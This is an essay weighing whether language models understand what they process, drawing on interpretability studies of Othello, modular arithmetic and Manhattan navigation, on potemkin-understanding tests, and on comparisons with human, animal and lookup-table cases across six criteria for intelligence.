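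Their example of a concept comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model released in 2024. Anthropic's researchers trained a second network to rewrite the model's vectors as combinations of a few "features", each a direction in the vector space. One feature became active when the text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in any of several languages, or when the model received a picture of it. It reached its highest values only for that bridge. The researchers then held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was. The model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

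The last step clearly showed that the feature affected the answer, which matters because a feature could be active whenever the bridge comes up without having any effect. In Beckmann and Queloz's simplified account of how a model recalls facts, strong weights lead from the bridge's feature to features for facts about it, such as being in San Francisco and having opened in 1937.

Some facts change from moment to moment, such as the positions of the discs in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C5", without showing it a board or any rules. It learned to name legal moves almost every time, even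 in games with an opening that the researchers had left out of its training.

To find out whether the model kept track of the board, researchers used probes, which are small programs that try to read a property from a network's vectors. A linear probe calculates

w · x + b

where x is the network's vector, w is a direction and b is a constant. A positive result means that the property is present. Neel Nanda and others found that such probes could tell, with near-perfect accuracy, whether each square was empty, held a disc of the player about to move, or held an opponent's disc. When the researchers altered this internal board, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

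Li compares the model to a crow that overhears two friends calling out their moves in a board game and begins to call out legal moves itself. The friends find seeds on its perch laid out like the pieces on their board, and when they rearrange the seeds, the crow's next call fits the new position.

### A network that adds by rotating

Beckmann and Queloz's main example of principled understanding is a network that learned to add around a circle, as we do with the hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a circle of 113 numbers, from 0 to 112. If a sum is 113 or more, we subtract 113, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126.

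They trained a transformer with one layer and 512 units on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary label to the network, with nothing to indicate that 55 comes after 54. After training, they worked out how it added two numbers, a and b:

1. It turns each number into an angle by multiplying it by w = 2πk/113, where k is the number of times the full range of numbers goes round the circle. For k = 1, the number 55 is at 175.2° and 71 is at 226.2°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine.

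2. It combines the two angles with the identities

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The angles add up to 401.4°, which is the same direction as 41.4°, the angle for 13. Dropping the full turn of 360° is equivalent to subtracting 113.

3. It gives every possible answer c the score

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

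   which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others.

4. It repeats this for several values of k and adds up the scores. With k = 1 alone, 13 would score 1 and 14 would score 0.998, which is almost a tie. The network used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these five count equally, 13 scores 5 and 14 scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested their account by removing the five frequencies from the network, which then did no better than chance. When they instead removed everything except those frequencies, the network did slightly better than before.

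The network memorised the training sums in its first 1,400 passes through them. It then gradually built the circular method, while its score on new sums stayed low. From about pass 9,400, training removed the memorised answers because it penalised large weights, and the score on new sums rose to nearly 100%. For thousands of passes, a test of the network's answers would have missed the general method forming inside it.

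Similar networks don't always add this way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings produced different mechanisms, so we can't tell from a perfect score which one a network uses. Researchers can also miss a tidy method by looking for the wrong pattern. Networks that multiply around a circle seemed to use a much messier method until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that they turn multiplication into addition. On a circle of seven numbers, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Adding the exponents gives 3⁵, which is 5 on the circle. Multiplying 2 by 6 directly gives 12, which is also 5 on the circle.

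Beckmann and Queloz think that the adding network meets the main conditions for understanding an explanation, because it replaced thousands of separate facts with the principle that unites them. That seems too generous, since the network can't explain why its method works or use it on a clock with twelve hours. A pocket calculator also follows a general rule for sums, and nobody thinks it understands arithmetic. The network does show, contrary to the next-word objection, that a system trained only to produce the next token can discover a rule.

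### Several methods at once

A large language model rarely relies on a single neat method. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one mechanism to estimate that the answer is near 92, a second to work out that it ends in 5, and a third to work out that it ends in 95. It combines these results to get 95. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms, some principled and others no better than memorised phrases or crude associations.

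Beckmann and Queloz worry that crude mechanisms in a language model may override better ones. Researchers have found a mechanism in language models that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, but the models still tend to reject valid arguments with absurd premises, such as "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions." Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a model's success in many cases doesn't give us the same reason to trust it as a person's would, because people try to explain many things with a few principles. But people also find valid arguments harder to accept when the conclusion is absurd, and they usually need training in logic to overcome this.

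### Directions without a map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network can predict legal moves nearly perfectly without tracking the state of the game. Its example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random will almost always make a legal move, even though it has no information about the board.

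In one study, researchers trained transformers on directions for journeys between Manhattan's 4,580 intersections, one on shortest routes and another on random ones. Nearly 100% of the turns that each network predicted were legal, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal vectors, could also usually identify the current intersection.

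Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks had a coherent map. If two routes reach the same corner and have the same destination, the same onward routes should be open. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 on this test and the one trained on random routes scored 0.50, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers drew the map implied by the second network's directions, it contained impossible streets, including some that would have to pass over others. Correct directions with random errors added at the same rate produced a much better map, so occasional mistakes don't explain the impossible streets.

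The researchers also forced the networks to take detours, as a closed road would. When 1% of turns were random detours, the network trained on shortest routes completed 69% of its journeys legally, down from 99% without detours. At 10% of turns, it completed only 8%.

Vafa's remark to the Harvard Gazette that the AI "didn't really have any kind of conception of Manhattan" fairly describes the network trained on shortest routes. But the strange map came from the network trained on random routes, which still completed 97% of its journeys when half its turns were detours. A driver who could do that would know a good deal about Manhattan, even if she drew an inaccurate map of it.

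The same tests complicate the evidence from Othello. Beckmann and Queloz are impressed by a version of the model trained on championship games, because its choice of move depended on squares all over the board, as an expert's does. But Vafa and colleagues found that this version usually failed to treat two openings alike when they led to the same board, and that it failed immediately when they forced unexpected moves on it. The version trained on random games did well on both tests. Using the whole board to choose a move is therefore weak evidence of understanding the game, unless the model can also cope with unusual play.

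### Kepler, Newton and a network that predicts orbits

The astronomer Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, and could predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of the sun and the planet and on the distance between them, F ∝ m₁m₂/r². His law also applies to problems other than orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits would also learn Newton's law.

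Researchers trained a transformer on ten million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it a little further to estimate the size of the force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its estimates. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The program found Newton's law every time when it used estimates from a comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

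Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours. It learned this poorly, and without accurate distances it could hardly find a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training to make it more robust. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they limited its input to the most recent positions, it computed forces, as Newton had.

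So predicting positions can lead a transformer to the right physics. People who already knew the answer chose these changes, which is a fair criticism, though Newton had help too, including Kepler's ellipses. A system that fails to find Newton's law may still understand something about orbits, since Kepler surely understood something about the planets before anyone knew what force kept them in orbit.

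These networks learned only from street directions or coordinates. A large language model was trained on thousands of books that discuss Newton's law, and the question is whether it can apply the law.

### Defining a rhyme and failing to write one

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues found that language models often couldn't use concepts they could define. GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. When asked to complete a poem in this scheme, it chose a word that didn't fit, then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

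Their definition starts from why exams work for people. Human misunderstandings follow patterns. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake. Let f be someone's way of sorting all possible uses of a concept into right and wrong, and f* the correct way. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if any person who answers all of S correctly must have f = f*. A model has potemkin understanding if

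f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

In other words, it passes an exam that only a person who understood could pass, and still gets the concept wrong elsewhere.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, the models still misjudged about 28% of examples, compared with 50% for guessing. They also failed on 40% of requests to produce an example and 40% of requests to edit one. For judging examples, the paper doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1, and reports the result as a "potemkin rate" of 0.55.

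The researchers also asked models to judge their own examples. GPT-4o's judgments were inconsistent with its examples about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for o3-mini, a reasoning model. In another test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. Here o3-mini's grade was wrong or inconsistent about a third of the time, so written reasoning didn't solve the problem.

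One failure in this last test concerned two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. Claude correctly answered that they were third cousins, then marked its answer wrong, a mistake that many people who know what a cousin is would also make.

That points to the study's greatest weakness, its lack of a human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that anyone who can define a concept clearly can also use it, and give examples of errors that they think no such person would make. Some of the examples are persuasive, but the assumption is false. Many of Eric Mazur's physics students could apply the textbook formulas without understanding the mechanics behind them. To find out whether potemkins occur only in machines, researchers would have to test people on the same 32 concepts and score them by the same rules.

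Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the reply that a definition alone is too easy a test. They also looked at concepts that a model had defined and then used correctly several times, and checked whether it answered ten further questions correctly. Requiring the earlier successes raised the success rate only modestly. But we would usually say that someone who is right 90% of the time understands the concept, and that person would get ten answers in a row right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

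All seven models in the main test dated from 2024 or early 2025, so the error rates can't be applied to today's models. Asking for a definition is still a poor way to find out whether a model understands a concept, and having the model apply the concept to unfamiliar examples is better.

### When a failure counts

Grzankowski and colleagues call arguments like these the "robustness strategy". If a model had an ability, it would succeed at every task for which that ability is enough, so a failure at one of these tasks should make us less confident that it has the ability. They accept this reasoning only when no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with having the ability. For instance, models used to miscount the letter r in "strawberry" because they received the word as tokens such as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as separate letters, so the mistake doesn't show that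 they couldn't count.

People's errors need to be interpreted with the same care. After studying a list with words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", many people confidently remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't on it. Many also answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah. We don't conclude from these errors that they have no memory or never understood the story.

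One way to tell an obstacle from a missing ability is to remove the obstacle. If a model counts letters correctly once someone puts spaces between them, it could count all along. A failure to rhyme may have a similar cause, since tokens don't show how words sound, but this wouldn't explain mistakes about game theory or the network's failure to handle detours in Manhattan. Those detours used only real streets and always left a way to the destination, and we expect someone who understands how the streets connect to find another route.

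### Would people pass?

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then tried to explain some of the devices in writing, step by step, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and fell further after a pointed question about each device. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the "illusion of explanatory depth". It was much weaker for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and for procedures.

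People's mental maps can be incoherent too. In 1983 Ian Moar and Gordon Bower asked residents of Cambridge, England, to estimate the angles at which familiar streets met. Three of the streets formed a triangle, whose angles must add up to 180°. The residents remembered the corners as closer to right angles than they were, so their estimates added up to more than that. No possible map fits those estimates, but the residents could still find their way home.

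If understanding required a complete and consistent internal model, hardly anyone would understand toilets or their own town. If we accepted that, the criterion would no longer separate people from machines. It is more reasonable to treat understanding as a matter of degree and to ask how much a system's internal model lets it do.

Such a model has to affect the system's answers, as the altered Othello board did. It should also represent a situation the same way however the system reached it, and help with tasks other than the one the system learned it from. It needn't be accurate in every respect. The London Underground map badly distorts distances, but it shows correctly which lines meet at which stations, and a passenger who can use it to get round a closed line understands the network well enough for that purpose.

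Understanding something also doesn't require knowing how one does it. Claude correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95, but when Anthropic's researchers asked how, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens. The researchers had found a different process inside the model. Similarly, fluent speakers put adjectives in the right order but usually can't state their rule for doing so.

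## The criteria tested on the same cases

Some requirements that sound reasonable for a machine would also exclude people. Requiring a complete and consistent mental map, for example, would do so. We can find such problems by testing each criterion on people, animals and imaginary machines as well as on language models. The comparison also has to be fair, and psychologists who study babies and animals have long experience in designing fair comparisons.

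### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish competence from performance. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines the terms so that they apply to machines too. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite knowing the material because she is nervous.

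Researchers readily accept that a high score may not show that a model is competent, but Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers are much slower to accept that a low score may not show that it isn't. For example, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked language models which was the better sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The models often did worse on such questions than when Hu and Frank compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. Answering the question requires an ability to talk about grammar, and a four-year-old can get her verbs right without it. In another case, people received training and feedback before a test on sentences with nested clauses, but the models received none. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

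Millière and Rathkopf describe a second bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model has no real competence if it matches human performance by a different method. They think competence depends on how general and flexible the method is. By this standard, a network that adds by an unfamiliar but general method is competent, unlike a table of memorised sums.

Allowances for obstacles can go too far, since someone can blame any failure on an obstacle. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to talk, perhaps only because their vocal tracts are the wrong shape. Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* describes how researchers removed this obstacle by raising a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and teaching him sign language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which is much better evidence that he lacked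 a competence than his failure to speak. With infants, the same approach produced evidence of competence. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface.

### Comparing others with an inflated picture of people

The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds by an exaggerated idea of what people can do. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, he finds it in the dispute over whether chimpanzees understand what others see and want. Sceptics such as Daniel Povinelli required chimpanzees to reason abstractly about mental states in very different situations. Yet Povinelli conceded that people don't rely on this ability in most of their everyday dealings with one another. Buckner's remedy is to apply the same scepticism to people that we apply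 to animals. He takes it from David Hume, who criticised philosophers for explaining the mind by a refinement of thought that "not only exceeds the capacity of mere animals but even of children".

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, extends the argument to neural networks. Critics point out that AlphaGo played over 100 million games of Go in training, while its opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that people learn from more examples than we usually assume. This is plausible for everyday objects, since a child who turns a cup over in her hands sees it from hundreds of angles. But it does little to explain away a 2,000-fold difference in games of Go, so people and machines may not do equally well even when we are equally sceptical about both.

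### Controls for horses, infants and machines

In 1904 a German horse called Clever Hans seemed able to do arithmetic. He tapped out the answers with his hoof, even when his trainer was away, and an official inquiry concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans was stopping when he saw tiny, unintended changes in the questioner's expression.

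Melanie Mitchell tells this story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* to argue that AI researchers should look for such alternative explanations as routinely as psychologists do. In 2026 she set out six principles for doing this in *AI Magazine*. One of her examples is a 2007 study in which infants watched a puppet trying to climb a hill. A helper puppet pushed it up and another puppet pushed it down, and nearly all the infants later reached for the helper. Other researchers noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill, and found that infants tended to choose whichever puppet was associated with the bouncing. The original team disputed this. In 2024, a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks claims about AI rarely get this much scrutiny.

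*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), from her own group, tested people and three reasoning models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside" and "above". Each puzzle shows how a few grids of coloured squares change, and the solver has to change a new grid in the same way. The study also asked for the rule behind each answer. OpenAI's o3 solved 77% of the puzzles when given the colours as numbers, while people, who saw pictures, solved 73%. But when the answers were right, the models' rules captured the intended idea only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people's rules. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the objects by size, then by the code number of their colour, and removed the first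 two.

With pictures, o3 solved only 6% of the puzzles, or 29% if it could write and run programs. But the models often stated the right rule and then failed to apply it, for instance because they misjudged the size of the grid. Scores alone therefore overrated the models with numbers and underrated them with pictures. Gemini's odd rule is less damning than it seems, because Gemini received numbers and the people didn't. Someone who saw only numbers might also have tried sorting them.

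Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want researchers to stop giving AI models tests made for people and to develop tests for AI instead. Such tests would help, but we would still need a common standard to say whether a model and a person share an ability. Buckner makes this point about animals, warning that without shared terms comparative psychology would split into human, chimpanzee and raven psychology. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, ask that we hold ourselves to any standard we apply to language models.

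### Nine cases and six criteria

The table applies a strict version of each criterion to nine cases:

- Behaviour: it could pass a long written examination with unfamiliar questions.
- Substrate: it consists of living cells.
- Neuron count: it has more neurons, or parts doing the same job, than a chimpanzee's 28 billion.
- Loops: its later results feed back into its earlier stages.
- Variable computation: it can take more steps over a harder question.
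- Internal model: it represents its subject in a way that it can use in new situations.

The two rows for adults with normal brains, and the two for a language model, describe what happens while they are answering.

| Case | Behaviour | Substrate | Neuron count | Loops | Variable computation | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult thinking | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Adult answering at a glance | partly | yes | yes | partly | no | yes |
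| Adult without a cerebellum | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Honeybee | no | yes | no | yes | partly | partly |
| Crow | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Lookup-table machine | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Model answering in one token | partly | no | no | no | no | partly |
| Same model with chain of thought | yes | no | no | yes | yes | partly |
| Simulated human brain | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

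Some entries are debatable. The honeybee gets "partly" for variable computation because, when a wrong choice brings a bitter taste, its relatives the bumblebees take longer over difficult colour choices and make fewer mistakes. Scientists disagree about whether a bee has a map of its surroundings or only remembers routes. The lookup-table machine gets "yes" for loops because it searches for the whole conversation so far, including its own replies. If a language model has a loop because it reads back its own text, so does the table. A critic who refuses to count such loops has to say what the model's loop lacks besides bandwidth.

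The behaviour and substrate criteria produce opposite results in five of the nine rows. Requiring both would exclude bees and crows, while treating either as sufficient would include the lookup table or the bee. Anyone who cites one or the other against a language model, depending on the model, is using criteria that conflict in most other cases.

Three of the criteria exclude people. The neuron count excludes the woman born without a cerebellum, and variable computation excludes anyone who answers at a glance. A strict demand for loops also excludes people who answer at a glance, if the first sweep of signals through the brain is enough for the answer. *Small but Mighty* (Fiez and Stoodley, 2024) reports that every well-studied person born without a cerebellum has had cognitive as well as motor difficulties, such as late speech or trouble at school. But the woman still understands things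 that no chimpanzee does.

Each of the six criteria covers something that hardly anyone would call intelligent. The lookup table meets the behavioural criterion, and a fingernail bed has living cells. A big enough untrained network has plenty of units, a smoke alarm can have a loop, and a few lines of code will search longer for the factors of a harder number. Even an internal model isn't enough by itself, since a satnav has a better map of Manhattan than most taxi drivers and can use it to get round a closed road.

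Every person gets a "yes" in only two columns, substrate and internal model. A critic who wants to include all people and exclude a model with chain of thought must therefore rely on living matter or on the quality of the model's internal model. Experiments can test the quality of the internal model. But Millière and Rathkopf note that if the definition of an ability requires living matter, a silicon system can't have the ability as a matter of logic, and no experiment on the system is relevant.

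### What the person could have done

Defenders of variable computation can answer that the adult who replies at a glance used little computation this time but could have stopped to think. On this view, the criterion is about her capacity, which she has even when she isn't using it. We usually talk about abilities this way. For example, we say that a lawyer understands contracts even when she is asleep.

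We can give the same answer for the language model. Llama 8B, for example, did far better at school mathematics when it wrote out its steps than when it answered at once, with the same parameters both times. Millière and Rathkopf give an example without any written steps. An experimental model that can run the same layers repeatedly had to fill a gap in a sentence. In the sentence, someone tried to put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the "____" were too big. After a few rounds the model favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks". If the capacity counts for the woman who answers at a glance, it also counts for these models when their users limit how much they compute before answering.

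"Capacity" must mean something fairly immediate, or it will include too much. A newborn has the capacity to become a lawyer but doesn't understand contracts. The sleeping lawyer only has to wake up, whereas the newborn has to learn for decades and will be a very different system by the end. A model that has to answer in one token is like the sleeping lawyer, because it only has to be allowed to write more, while an untrained network is like the newborn.

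The defence doesn't work for neuron count, because the woman without a cerebellum will never grow the missing neurons. Nor does it help that members of her species normally have them, since belonging to a species that can see doesn't enable a blind man to see. If her understanding depended on neurons in other people's heads, we could no longer use her own answers to find out whether she understands.

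Capacity also can't explain what a person understands at the time. If she grasps a shouted warning in half a second, the thinking she might have done afterwards didn't contribute to her understanding.

### Lasting memory

When other criteria fail, critics often turn to memory. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it doesn't remember yesterday's conversation unless the software has saved some of it. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) lists memory for particular events and lifelong learning among the brain functions that are hard to infer from behaviour, and that AI models therefore don't pick up well in training.

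In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison was 27, and for the remaining 55 years of his life he could form almost no new memories of facts or events. He forgot people he had just met as soon as his attention moved elsewhere. But he scored 112 on an IQ test two years after the operation, enjoyed crosswords and could hold a conversation. Psychologists who studied him for decades never concluded that he didn't understand what they said.

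Molaison had a normal memory until he was 27, and a critic might point out that he relied on what he had learned before then. But a language model also learned what it knows before its parameters were fixed. His case is more awkward for the critic than for the model's defender, because the capacity defence doesn't apply. The tissue was gone, so he couldn't have remembered even if he had tried harder.

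Cases of children with similar damage suggest that remembering events isn't needed for acquiring knowledge either. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampus was damaged at birth or in childhood. They couldn't reliably recall what had happened that day, but they had gone to ordinary schools and learned to read, and their factual knowledge was average or a little below. They had a lasting memory for facts, though, so their cases don't show that someone could learn without any lasting memory.

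Notes can replace some of what is missing. *Agentic Large Language Models* compares the text in front of a model to working memory, its parameters to long-term knowledge, and the files its software keeps to a notebook. Some philosophers count a notebook a person reliably consults as part of that person's memory. For a language model, notes can even work better than parameters. Models that had learned the name of a celebrity's parent in training often couldn't name the celebrity when given the parent, but had no difficulty when the fact was in the text they were reading.

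Still, Molaison could not have held most jobs, and a model that starts each day with no memory of the last will repeat mistakes that a trainee would make only once. If intelligence includes learning, this is a real gap in their intelligence, but both could still understand the lease in front of them.

### Colour without sight

The other late addition is sensory grounding. John Locke thought that a person born blind could never have a real idea of colour, and one might say the same about a model that has only read about it. In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues compared what sighted adults and adults born blind know about colour. The blind adults were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red, but the two groups gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do. Both expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match in colour more often than two cars,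 and they reasoned similarly about invented objects.

Blind people therefore understand a good deal about colour without having seen any, and must have learned much of it from what others say. They presumably don't know what it is like to see yellow, but that is a gap in experience. A similar structure can form in a language model. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports a finding that models trained only on text arrange colour words in a pattern that matches how people perceive the colours.

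A defender of grounding can reply that blind people have touched and tasted bananas. This is a good reply, because no one has ever learned a language without any senses, so no human case tests the claim that understanding needs *some* perceptual contact with the world. But the reply also makes the grounding requirement much weaker. If touch can ground a blind woman's talk about bananas, and other people's words can ground her talk about their colour, then a model with a camera may already have enough grounding. A model that deletes a file and then can't open it also has some contact with what "delete" refers to, although it receives the result as text.

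### Criteria that came after the fact

A critic who looks for something a successful model lacks will always find it, because models lack many things that people have, such as bodies and childhoods. A criterion therefore deserves more trust if someone held it before language models worked well and used it to predict a failure that then occurred. A criterion proposed later can still be right. For example, nobody knew that BERT relied on words such as "not" until after it had done well. But a later criterion is fitted to results that are already known, so it should be used to make a correct new prediction before we trust it much.

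None of the six criteria in the table was invented to exclude language models. Most are decades older, and even Graves's networks with variable computation came before the first transformer. The internal model is among the oldest criteria. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that organisms carry a small-scale model of the world in their heads, and in 1948 Edward Tolman reported that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never used.

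The criteria differ much more in how well they predicted what AI systems can do. Searle's argument predicts no failure, because he granted that the room's answers could be perfect. A strict neuron count wrongly implied that a network with fewer units than a mouse has neurons could not explain a contract. Hofstadter's expectation about loops was wrong too, as he said himself.

The variable computation criterion did better in a narrow form. Theorists argued that a model answering in one pass would struggle with problems that need many sequential steps, and experiments found that such models do. LeCun's broader prediction, that a system able to use more computation on harder problems would not be a token predictor, failed within the year.

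The internal-model criterion has also worked well when critics have used it to make particular predictions. Researchers expected a system without a coherent map to get lost on a detour, so they forced detours on the network trained on Manhattan's shortest routes, and it got lost. The representation of the board that researchers found inside the Othello network is hard to reconcile with LeCun's 2022 argument that models of this type lack world models in principle.

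Even the objection that a model only predicts the next word can produce a good test. Tom McCoy and colleagues reasoned that if training on prediction affects how models behave, they should make more mistakes when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was likely and 13% when it was unlikely. Reasoning models do much better, but their accuracy still depends somewhat on how likely the answer is. These results are evidence about how the models work and where they go wrong, but they don't show that the models understand nothing, since people also miss misprints in predictable sentences.

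Grounding has a mixed record. Harnad stated the grounding problem in 1990. For their 2020 octopus story, Bender and Koller gave the question about the bear to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and got nonsense. Later models answered it sensibly.

Of the criteria, lasting memory looks most like one added after the fact. Definitions of intelligence have long included learning, but psychologists had known about Molaison since the 1950s and did not make the ability to form new memories a condition for understanding. Someone who applies that condition only to machines has to explain why it didn't apply to him.

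### Adding up the columns

No single criterion sorts the nine cases well, but a weighted cluster of criteria might do better. If "yes" scores 1, "partly" ½ and "no" 0, and all six columns count equally, then with a threshold of 4 every person passes, along with the crow and the simulated brain. The model with chain of thought scores 3.5 and fails. If substrate and neuron count are instead given no weight, and behaviour and internal model are given double weight, then with a threshold of 3.5 the same cases pass, and so does the model with chain of thought, which scores 5.

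Both sets of weights include all the people and exclude the lookup table, and they differ only in whether they include the model. We therefore can't use the familiar cases to choose between them, and anyone who chooses based on whether the model is included has assumed the answer.

Another fault of adding scores is that it ranks the lookup table above the model that answers in one token, by 2 to 1 in the first version and 3 to 2 in the second, although the model can work out some answers and the table can't work out any. The table gets full marks for behaviour even though we know that every reply was stored in advance. A good performance should count for less once we know it came from a table, but a simple sum can't make that adjustment.

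One could instead choose the weights that best predict how systems do on unfamiliar work. Researchers would score many people, animals and machines on each criterion, give them new problems suited to their senses and bodies, and see which criteria helped predict the results. Being made of living cells would be given weight only if living systems did better than machines with the same scores on the other criteria. This method would test the criteria fairly, but it would identify signs of intelligence rather than define it.

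It may also be better to keep the scores separate. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) divides cognition into separate abilities and compares AI systems with people on each. An article in *Science* that year, summarised in CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), objects that the idea of humanlike intelligence still influences how people assess AI too much, and this objection partly applies to a profile measured against people. But the owner of a law firm would learn from such a profile that a model can find a contradiction in a lease but won't remember it the next day unless someone saves its notes.
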